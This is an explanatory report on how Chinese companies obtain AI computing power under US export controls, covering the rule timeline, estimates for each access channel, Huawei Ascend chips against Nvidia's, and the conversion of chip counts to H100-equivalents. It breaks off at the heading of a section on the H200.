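# China's domestic AI chips and its access to computing power under US export controls

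## What the US controls restrict and how China gets computing power

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to build and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, first restricted the chips and the machines that make them. It later added the memory used in the chips and, in November 2026, the foreign data centres that rent AI chips to Chinese companies. Chinese companies have still kept acquiring computing power. They buy some foreign chips legally, make others at home, smuggle some in and rent many more abroad. Outsiders have to estimate the amounts because smuggling is covert and cloud companies do not disclose how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

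### The parts of an AI chip

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, more precisely called a die, or the finished package that a customer buys. The two main parts of a packaged AI chip are the logic die, which does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data in stacked memory dies and feeds it to the logic die. Both sit on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, whose thousands of short connections carry far more data than a circuit board could. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers now put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

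Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, designs its chips and leaves the manufacturing to others. TSMC of Taiwan makes the logic dies and does the packaging, while the HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Huawei, which designs the Ascend line, the largest Chinese line by volume, is trying to get its logic dies from SMIC and its memory from CXMT, both Chinese firms, but has not fully succeeded. The research group Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled both. Its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC, and one version probably replaces HBM with a slower kind of memory that CXMT could already make in quantity. Every chip needs both logic dies and memory, so the number of finished chips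 is limited by whichever part is scarcest, which in 2026 is HBM, according to Epoch AI's analysis.

Both uses require many chips. Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters over many calculations. Nvidia's H100, first shipped in 2022, has a peak 8-bit speed of nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations, for example, would take one H100 about 1,600 years, and 20,000 of them a month. Real runs take longer because chips sit idle while waiting for data from one another, and they wait longer in larger clusters.

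Inference, the running of a finished model for its users, is often limited by memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. The best version of the Ascend 950 holds 144 gigabytes, so one copy of the model fills seven chips even before it handles any requests, and a popular service runs many copies. The chips also have to reread the parameters repeatedly as they generate an answer, so memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second, often matters more than calculation speed.

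### What the United States has restricted, and why

BIS justified the first controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) on the grounds that China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) named two objectives: slowing China's development of advanced AI with military uses, and impairing its domestic chip industry. The second objective is needed partly because of the first, since a ban on chips alone would give China more reason to make its own and so strengthen the industry that BIS wants to hold back.

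The rules grade chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. The main steps were these:

- October 2022: BIS restricted advanced chips, goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and tools for Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned models but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, and so stayed legal.
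- October 2023: In BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the bureau dropped the test of data exchange that Nvidia had designed around and added one of performance density. It also required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China.
- December 2024: BIS put controls on HBM and on 24 types of chipmaking equipment.
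- January 2025: BIS issued two rules within days. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, took effect on 13 January with compliance due mostly from 15 May, as Covington (2025) set out, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it; BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) made chip factories check their customers more closely, after what BNN Bloomberg (2025) described as the secret diversion of TSMC-made chips to Huawei.
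- April 2025: The US government told Nvidia (2025) on 9 April that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules.
- January 2026: With BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applications to sell China the much stronger H200 moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. President Trump had announced the sales on 8 December 2025, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, as JD Supra recounts.
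- November 2026: A rule in force from 19 November requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the same rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The US has both tightened and loosened its export controls, so whether a chip can legally be sold to China depends on the date. US permission also doesn't guarantee that a chip will reach China. After the US lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip.

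The main objection to the controls came from Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026. He long argued that they would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American firms out of the market, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia had the most to lose from the controls, but his claim could still be right, and it can be checked against the production record. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* responds to his second argument, that China already has enough computing power for frontier AI because AI work runs in parallel and a country with weaker chips can use four or ten times as many. That argument is weakened by Huawei's shortage of memory, since using more chips requires more memory, as well as more packaging and more wiring between them.

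Most of the criticism in Congress is that the controls are too loose. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives renting computing power as lawmakers' chief example. BIS adopted that view in November, describing the new rule as a way to stop buyers from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

### The four channels

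Chinese companies get access to chips in four ways. Licensed imports are foreign chips that the maker sold to China lawfully, including those that needed no licence at the time. Domestic production covers Chinese-designed chips. Smuggling brings controlled chips into China in breach of US rules. Remote access means using chips in a data centre outside China over a network, usually by renting them.

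ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is the fullest public attempt to estimate all four. It counts chips accumulated up to roughly the start of 2026 and converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e) by multiplying the number of chips of each type by that type's peak 8-bit speed as a fraction of an H100's. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's speed, so 1.5 million H20s come to 224,000 H100e.

| Channel | Median, H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
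|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' public filings |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports, chip specifications |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Indictments, press investigations |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Known data-centre projects, tenders |

The channels overlap. An Ascend 910C with smuggled Korean memory belongs under domestic production, with a note that China could not have finished it without the foreign memory. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and American and Singaporean authorities have also investigated it over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. The same shipment of its chips could easily be counted in two rows of the table.

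### Owned and rented, stock and flow

The first three channels put hardware inside China, where the US government can hardly take it back. Rented computing power lasts only as long as the contract and the law allow, and until this autumn the law allowed most of it. A Chinese company could generally rent controlled chips from another company, even though it could not freely buy the same chips for its own site in Malaysia, for example. The restriction on buying applied there because the 2023 licence requirement depends on where the buyer is headquartered, which BIS repeated in guidance of May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power now have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

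Each source's share of China's computing power depends on whether rented chips are counted. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, smuggled chips provide a quarter of the computing power inside China but only 16% of all the computing power Chinese companies can use, including rented chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled share at roughly a third of China's total, but it uses a higher estimate of the number of smuggled chips and excludes rented ones.

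Stock and flow are also easy to confuse. The stock is all the computing power in place on a given date, and the flow is what a year adds to it. This year's stock equals last year's plus the flow, minus the chips that have failed or gone out of use (ChinaTalk leaves out this subtraction). Because each generation of chips is much faster than the last, one year's flow can exceed the existing stock. ChinaTalk quotes a total of 20 million H100e for all the chips the leading designers had ever sold, which would give China about 14%. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million in 2026. Huawei's output for the year, at 880,000 H100e, is less than 4% of that. China's share of the total stock can therefore fall quickly even while its own stock grows.

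Flow is also the better guide to smuggling, since smugglers sell to people who want more chips than they can get this year.

### How a Monte Carlo estimate works

Most figures for smuggled and rented chips come from Monte Carlo simulations, a method for combining several uncertain estimates. To estimate smuggling in 2024, Epoch AI follows the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in multiplying the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each one handled. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, so Epoch AI uses a range of roughly 38 to 150. The number of chips per seller is much less certain, with a range of 204 to 12,000 a year.

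A computer picks one value from each range, choosing likely values more often than unlikely ones, and multiplies them. One draw might be 60 sellers with 1,000 chips each, or 60,000 chips; the next might be 110 sellers with 5,000 each, or 550,000. ChinaTalk's version for 2025, which has its own inputs, repeats this 200,000 times. The median is the middle result when all the results are sorted by size. The 90% interval is the range left after removing the lowest 5% and the highest 5%, and the estimator is 90% confident that the true value lies within it.

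The simulation only works out what the assumed ranges imply, so if those ranges are wrong, the answer is wrong, however many draws it runs. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the model included a single new case, in which prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of a scheme worth about $2.5 billion.

Adding estimates for different periods also requires care with their ranges. ChinaTalk's range for all smuggling, 193,500 to 1,345,000, equals the sum of the low ends for 2024 and 2025 to the sum of the high ends. If the errors in the two years are independent, this range is too wide for 90% confidence, because both errors will rarely fall at the same extreme. Treating linked errors as independent makes the range too narrow. Epoch AI guards against this by giving the different parts of 2025 a shared random component, so that a market that is bigger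 than expected in spring tends to be bigger in autumn too.

### When smuggling would become unnecessary

Smuggling becomes unnecessary only if the other channels together supply enough chips, of sufficient quality, at a competitive cost. Each buyer needs all three at once. Large numbers of slow chips do not help a company whose training run needs fast ones. If Huawei can make an excellent chip only in small numbers, most customers will have to go without it. A chip that sells for half the price but runs at a quarter of the speed costs twice as much per calculation.

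Besides domestic chips, China uses foreign chips that are bought legally or smuggled in. Events in 2025 suggest that buyers switch between these two channels fairly readily. While the United States was blocking sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, from April to July, traders smuggled in more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips, by the Financial Times's count. Grey-market demand seemed to drop when Washington lifted the block, though Epoch AI could not tell whether it recovered after Beijing restricted the H20 itself. The legal channel has since narrowed again. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping the approved chips.

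An estimator who wants to judge all this works roughly in the following order:

1. Fix the unit, the date and the boundary, above all whether rented chips count.
2. Compare Chinese chips with Nvidia's, since a count of units says little until each type has a conversion rate.
3. Count legal purchases, where the evidence is best.
4. Count the logic dies that China can make or has stockpiled, then the memory, and let the scarcer of the two set the number of finished chips.
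5. Estimate smuggled chips, and after them rented ones, where the evidence is thinnest.
6. Add the channels up, remove chips that appear twice, and check the sum against an independent figure. The demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by asking how much computing power China's AI workloads would require.
7. Project the yearly flows forward, with an allowance for how the controls themselves alter Chinese chipmaking, and hold the result against the three conditions.

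## Comparing Chinese chips with Nvidia's

Chinese companies use chips whose speeds differ more than tenfold, so an estimator has to convert them to a common unit before adding them up. The two usual units, the H100-equivalent (H100e) and the total processing performance (TPP) of the US rules, both measure peak calculation speed:

- H100e = peak 8-bit speed ÷ 1,979
- TPP = peak speed × bit length

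Speeds are in trillions of operations a second, and 1,979 is the H100's own peak at 8 bits.

The bit length, or precision, is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to calculate with, and halving the length usually doubles a chip's speed. The H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 989 trillion at 16, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way (1,979 × 8 = 15,832 and 989 × 16 = 15,824). The H20 peaks at 296 trillion at 8 bits, so its TPP is 2,368 and it counts as 0.15 H100e.

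Both units use the chip's speed on dense calculations, in which it multiplies every number. Nvidia's brochures also list a sparse speed, which is twice as high but applies only when half of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip.

Huawei's Ascend 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, the format in which the H100 reaches 1,979 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI instead divides the chip's 16-bit speed by the H100's 989 trillion. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put the 16-bit speed at 752 trillion, which gives 0.76 H100e. The 910C can also calculate with 8-bit integers. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, report results per chip and per unit of calculation speed, and dividing the first by the second gives a peak of about 1,500 trillion, also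 0.76 of an H100.

Neither unit accounts for memory, which matters greatly for the H20. Nvidia cut the chip's calculation speed to satisfy the rules but gave it 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, more than the H100's 3.35. One H20 therefore equals 0.15 of an H100 by calculation speed and 1.2 by memory bandwidth. The 1.5 million H20s in ChinaTalk's count come to only 224,000 H100e, but they have the memory bandwidth of 1.8 million H100s. Huawei also compares better by bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM in 2026, its output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's by calculation speed and 1.4% by bandwidth. Estimates of how many users China can serve should therefore total memory bandwidth as well as calculation speed.

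### The chips side by side

Huawei announced the Ascend 950 series in September 2025 (Xu, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, 2025), and Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the specifications. The table compares both versions of the 950 with the 910C and three Nvidia chips. The B300, Nvidia's leading chip of 2025, represents the frontier.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | H100e | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | First shipped |
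|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | 2024 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 141 | 4.8 | 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 2.3 | 288 | 8.0 | 2025 |
| Ascend 910C | 1,500 (integers) | 0.76 | 128 | 3.2 | 2024–25 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 0.51 | 128 | 1.6 | Early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 0.51 | 144 | 4.0 | Autumn 2026 |

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model trained on B300s, gives the chip's 16-bit peak as 2,250 trillion, half the speed given here. Blablová and Rahman list 2,500 trillion, which would make the B300 2.5 H100e.

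Huawei's 2026 chip, the 950, is slower at 8 bits than its 2025 chip, the 910C. The 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C has two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because SMIC, which makes more of the dies than before, gets a better yield from small ones. However, the 950 handles 8-bit floating-point numbers directly and reaches 2,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits, so it beats the 910C on models that can run at 4 bits.

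The gap between Huawei and Nvidia also depends on the measure. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950 in 4-bit calculations and 4.5 times as fast in 8-bit calculations, and it has twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. Huawei compares better with the chips Nvidia has sold legally to China. The 950DT has the same bandwidth as the H20, 50% more memory and more than three times the calculation speed. The H200 is still twice as fast as the 950DT and has a fifth more bandwidth.

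Huawei seems to have kept to its schedule for the Ascend 950DT, which it promised for the fourth quarter of 2026. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reported on 20 November that the first cluster built on the chip had begun operating in China the week before to serve customers abroad. Huawei's cloud was due to offer Ascend 950 clusters in China from 30 September and elsewhere from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

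### Why the 950 comes in two versions

A language model answers a request in two stages. In the prefill stage, it reads the prompt. All of the text is available at once, so the chip can fetch a block of parameters from memory and apply it to thousands of tokens (the fragments of words that models work with) before fetching the next block. Calculation speed usually limits how fast this stage runs. In the decode stage, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For every token, the chip has to fetch the parameters again, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results from the conversation so far. Memory bandwidth is therefore usually the limit in this stage.

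China Telecom's Xing 4 model, for example, uses 17 billion parameters for each token, or 17 gigabytes at one byte each. A chip with a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second can read them about 235 times a second, compared with about 94 times at 1.6 terabytes a second. Operators partly get around this limit by processing many users' requests together, so that each read of the parameters serves all of them, but the chip must still read each user's cache separately.

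Huawei uses the same logic dies in both versions of the 950 but varies the memory. HBM is scarce in China, so Huawei keeps it for the 950DT, which is meant for decode and training, and gives the 950PR a slower memory that is good enough for prefill. The type of slower memory is uncertain. Converge Digest describes it as a cheaper kind of HBM that Huawei calls HiBL 1.0. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory common in phones, because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. The 950PR's bandwidth supports Epoch AI's view, since it is half the 910C's for the same capacity. Nvidia's closest product to the 950PR is the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a workstation and server card with the same 4-bit speed and bandwidth.

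The 950PR and 950DT thus each have about half the calculation speed of an H100, but the 950PR has about half its bandwidth while the 950DT has 1.2 times as much. H100e gives both versions the same value, so a forecast of Huawei's output in that unit does not show how much of it would be suited to decode. Huawei also lists a 950DT with 96 gigabytes of memory, which Epoch AI assumes is the version that ships in 2026. A model that takes up 1,000 gigabytes would need eleven of those chips, compared with seven of the 950DTs with more memory.

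### Linking many weak chips

Huawei makes up for weaker chips partly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, which Zuo and colleagues describe, joins 384 Ascend 910Cs on one fast network across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 chips in a single rack. In peak speed, the Huawei system is equivalent to about 290 H100s and an NVL72 of B300s to about 165. Huawei therefore gets about 1.8 times the calculation speed from more than five times as many chips.

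Both networks are non-blocking, meaning all the chips can send data at their full rate at once, whichever chips they send it to. An engineer can check this by dividing the system in half and working out whether the links between the halves could carry everything the chips on one side can send. Each chip can send 400 gigabytes a second in CloudMatrix and 900 in NVL72.

Huawei has not managed to build a non-blocking network for thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI. Its newer system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and up to eight pods through another layer of switches, for a total of 8,192 chips. Data sent to a neighbouring chip takes a short, fast route, but data sent to another pod passes through links that many chips share and that may be congested. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes a second per chip, which is the combined rate at which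 a chip can send data into the network and receive data from it. A buyer would need to know how much data can cross from one half of the system to the other per second, but Huawei has not published that figure.

How much this matters depends on the workload. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. An operator can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so that each chip holds few parameters and the system uses the memory bandwidth of all of them. Zuo and colleagues put one expert of DeepSeek's R1 model on each of 320 dies. In this arrangement the chips exchange many very small messages, for which link bandwidth matters less.

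Training involves much larger exchanges of data, and the software has to keep most of them between nearby chips. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), by China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes how the company did this on a cluster of 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, which would fill 21 CloudMatrix systems. The chips gathered parameters only from others on the same fast network, and the slower links between systems were used only to combine results from different copies of the model. In a test on 1,024 processors, training was about 14.5% faster with this arrangement than with a conventional pipeline, in which each group of chips handles a few layers and passes its output to the next group.

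Estimates based on chip counts per system need care, because "up to" gives only the maximum. AAP's *Huawei's SuperPoD Portfolio Creates New Option for Global Computing*, a Huawei press release of March 2026, gives the Atlas 950 up to 8,192 chips. A full system would be equivalent to about 4,100 H100e, or 25 racks of B300s. The system Huawei exhibited in July had 1,024 chips, according to Jin (2026) in *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти*. It would equal about three racks. Jin's figure of 256 terabytes of memory works out at 250 gigabytes per chip. No version of the 950 chip has that much, so the total presumably includes memory in other parts of the system.

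The same problem affects estimates of the installed base. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes of 910Cs by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all of them were full CloudMatrix 384s, they would hold at least 384,000 chips, or 290,000 H100e. The total would be lower if some were smaller systems.

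### CANN and CUDA

Software determines how much of a chip's peak speed a user gets. Nvidia released CUDA, its platform for programming its chips, in 2007, and most AI software was built on it. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, came out more than ten years later. Blablová and Rahman write that developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented, and Huawei has sent teams of engineers to large customers to help them move their code to it.

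Differences in software can outweigh differences in hardware. According to Epoch AI, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis measured one rack of Nvidia chips running two different serving programs. At the same speed per user, the rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program and 9,228 with the other.

The best-known failure on Ascend chips is DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The Ascend 950 should be somewhat easier to work with. Earlier Ascends required programmers to arrange their data in long rows for the chip to process together. The 950 also supports the style of programming used in Nvidia's CUDA, in which a programmer writes instructions for a single thread and the chip runs many threads at once.

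*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) is the most detailed independent account of CANN. Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, set up two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 devices, using Huawei's adaptation of vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. Neither version worked until Yu had made twelve changes to the source code. One of the faults silently corrupted the model's output rather than causing a crash. Yu also had to switch off several speed-enhancing features and run a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a failure.

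Even then, the text-only model worked best with about four streams of requests at a time. At six, the queue filled up and total output fell. Yu did not test an Nvidia machine for comparison, so the study does not show how much slower the Ascends were. The models also used some of the newest and least tested features. Both models eventually ran correctly. Yu concludes that the hardware is capable and that the main drawback is the engineering time needed to use it.

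### Measured results from Huawei and DeepSeek

Companies with more engineers have got much better results. Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the cloud company SiliconFlow, served DeepSeek-R1 on a CloudMatrix 384. They measured 6,688 tokens a second per chip in prefill and 1,943 in decode, with less than 50 milliseconds between tokens for each user. When they required less than 15 milliseconds, decode throughput fell to 538 tokens a second per chip.

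They also report that the system produced more tokens per unit of peak calculation speed than published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800. For decode, this measure can overstate the 910C's performance. The chip has about 95% of an H100's memory bandwidth but only 76% of its calculation speed, so if memory bandwidth limits decode speed, the 910C will score about a quarter higher without being any faster. The comparison also uses results that other teams obtained with different software.

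DeepSeek published figures from its live service on 1 December 2026, along with DeepInfer, the program it uses to serve its models. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash already handles heavy traffic on the Ascend 950DT. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that, with inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received 138 tokens a second. Reading 98,000 new tokens in that time would require a speed of about 350,000 a second, over 50 times what Huawei measured on one 910C. The system had therefore probably already processed and cached most of the input. The figures are still better evidence than a demonstration, because they come from a commercial service with paying users. Other companies can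 now use DeepSeek's code, so fewer of them should have to repeat Yu's repairs.

### Which models China has trained on its own chips

Serving a model on Chinese chips is now common, but training one on them is harder. Training starts with pre-training, which takes the most computing power and teaches the model general patterns from a huge body of text. Post-training then adjusts the model to follow instructions and reason. Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, wrote in June that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips.

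There were earlier, smaller cases. The company iFlytek reportedly trained its Spark 3.5 model entirely on Chinese hardware by January 2024. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) adds that Baidu continued the pre-training of a model on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips, and that Ant Group trained its Ling model on a mixture of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips. The record for 2026 is longer:

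| Model and developer | Work done on Chinese chips | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Xing 4, 285 billion parameters (China Telecom) | Training and serving | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs for training |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | Training | Cluster of 50,000 domestic AI cards |
| Seed-OSS (ByteDance) | Pre-training | Domestic chips |
| V4, 1.6 trillion parameters (DeepSeek) | Post-training, by a team that Huawei led | About 1,000 Ascend 910Cs |
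| V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek) | Serving | Ascend 950DTs |

Most of these reports come from the developers or from Chinese state media. Chi and Xu, who cover Xing 4, LongCat-2.0 and Seed-OSS, write for the state-run *Global Times*. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) points out that the source for DeepSeek's V4 is the Shenzhen city government. China Telecom has given the most evidence, publishing a technical report and streaming the state of its training cluster live for three days in November.

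That technical report also describes how China Telecom had to adapt its model to the 910C, which is strong at multiplying matrices but relatively weak in memory bandwidth and in the smaller operations between multiplications. The company gave the model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrow ones, so that the chips would spend more of their time multiplying matrices. *TeleChat to Xing4* reports that this made training about 10% faster. A lab that designs its models for Nvidia's chips first would have to redesign them for Ascends or give up some speed.

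These runs show that Chinese chips can now train large models, but the clusters are small by frontier standards. At 20% of their peak 16-bit speed, 8,192 Ascend 910Cs would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations a month, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take them more than two and a half years. Meituan's 50,000 cards would need about five months if each is as fast as a 910C.

DeepSeek's next model would be a more telling case, given its failure with R2. The company reportedly plans to train the model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, but so far this is only a plan. The report comes from the *STAR Market Daily*, which cites several people in the industry (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Chinese labs still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them, according to Epoch AI. Analysts told the Associated Press in September that training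 in China still often relies on American chips (ABC News, *Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, 2026).

### Common errors in comparing chips

Speeds measured at different precisions are easy to confuse, which can make a Chinese chip look better or worse than it is. Huawei advertises 2 petaflops (2,000 trillion operations a second) for the 950 at 4-bit precision, almost the same as the H100's 1,979 trillion at 8-bit precision. At 8 bits, the 950 reaches only 1 petaflop, about half the H100's speed. Dividing the 910C's 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed gives 0.38 H100e, half the correct value.

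A similar error is to mistake one die for a whole chip, since many chips now contain two. *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists the 910C at 378.9 trillion operations a second, 64 gigabytes of memory and 1.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, but those figures are for one die, and the finished chip has twice as much of each. Yu's machine had 16 devices with 64 gigabytes each. These could be 16 of the older 910B chips, or eight 910Cs with each die appearing as one device. Nvidia announced its Rubin system in 2025 as the NVL144, counting dies, and renamed it the NVL72 in 2026, counting finished chips.

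The largest errors come from treating peak speed as delivered speed. The H100's peak at 16 bits is 989 trillion operations a second, but SemiAnalysis measured 700 to 750 trillion when the chip did nothing but multiply large matrices. Real training can be far slower. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports a median of about 20% of peak, or roughly 200 trillion operations a second, for a small language model on H100s. The B300s in the *Beam Model Technical Report* reached 21% of peak in steady running and 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

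A comparison is fair only if both chips did the same kind of work. DeepSeek tested the 910C and found that it had about 60% of an H100's performance. Blablová and Rahman take this to mean 60% of the H100's peak, which would be 593 trillion operations a second, or about 80% of the 910C's own peak. If DeepSeek meant 60% of what an H100 delivers in practice, the 910C reached only 420 to 450 trillion. Anyone who compared the 593 trillion with the 200 trillion from a real training run would wrongly conclude that the 910C is three times as fast as an H100.

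Totals in H100e are calculated from peak speeds, so they are accurate only if Chinese and American chips reach the same share of their peaks. Ascends probably reach a smaller share, because Huawei's CANN software is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. If DeepSeek's estimate of 60% is right, a 910C delivers 0.6 times the performance of an H100 in use, about a fifth less than the 0.76 calculated from peak speeds. The same reduction would lower ChinaTalk's estimate for domestic chips from 904,000 H100e to about 710,000.

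## Counting the chips China has bought legally

Nvidia and AMD, the American companies that have sold China nearly all of its legal foreign AI chips, publish their revenue every quarter. Analysts estimate the number of chips sold by taking the companies' revenue from China, subtracting sales of other products such as gaming cards, and dividing the rest by the average price of an AI chip. Multiplying that number by the chip's speed relative to an H100 gives the total in H100-equivalents (H100e).

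The companies do not report a price for each model, so the estimator has to assume one. The calculation works better for chips Nvidia designed only for China, because every unit sold counts toward China's total. For chips Nvidia sold worldwide, the estimator also has to guess China's share.

ChinaTalk, which takes its unit numbers from Epoch AI's data, is more confident in its estimate of legal purchases than in its estimates for other channels. The high end of its 90% interval is 1.4 times the low end for legal purchases, 2 times for domestic production, 3 times for remote access and 7 times for smuggling. Legal sellers have no reason to hide their sales, and misreporting their revenue would break securities law.

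### The chips Nvidia designed to fit the rules

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it both calculated quickly and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia made the A800 by cutting the A100's exchange rate to 400 gigabytes a second without changing its calculation speed, and made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. Chinese customers bought similar numbers of A800s and H800s before BIS restricted both in October 2023, but the H800s added about three times as much computing power because each is about three times as fast. An H800 counts as one H100e, although its slower links are a disadvantage when thousands of chips train one model.

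The October 2023 rule dropped data-exchange speed as a criterion, so Nvidia had to reduce calculation speed instead. The rule required a licence for any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and for chips between 2,400 and 4,800 except those with the lowest performance density. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, and Nvidia sold it without a licence until April 2025.

ChinaTalk's count, rounded, is as follows:

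| Chip | Legal sales to China | Units | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020–22 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | Until 2022 | 3,000 | 0.19 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | 2022–23 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 2022–23 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | Until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | After October 2023 | 32,500 | 0.66 | 21,500 |
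| **Total** | | **1,966,000** | | **463,000** |

The H20 accounts for three-quarters of the chips but less than half of the computing power. The H800 accounts for 6% of the chips and a quarter of the computing power.

Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide. The total also includes any A100s that have worn out, and the oldest A100s are now about six years old.

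The conversion rate for AMD's MI308X looks too high. At 0.66 H100e, the chip would have a TPP of about 10,500, more than twice the level at which the 2023 rule required a licence, yet AMD designed it as an equivalent of the H20. If it is actually about as fast as the H20, the total falls by about 17,000 H100e, or less than 4%, and stays well within ChinaTalk's range of 395,000 to 570,000. Even so, estimators should check each conversion rate against the rule in force when the chip was on sale.

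### The decision to allow the H200

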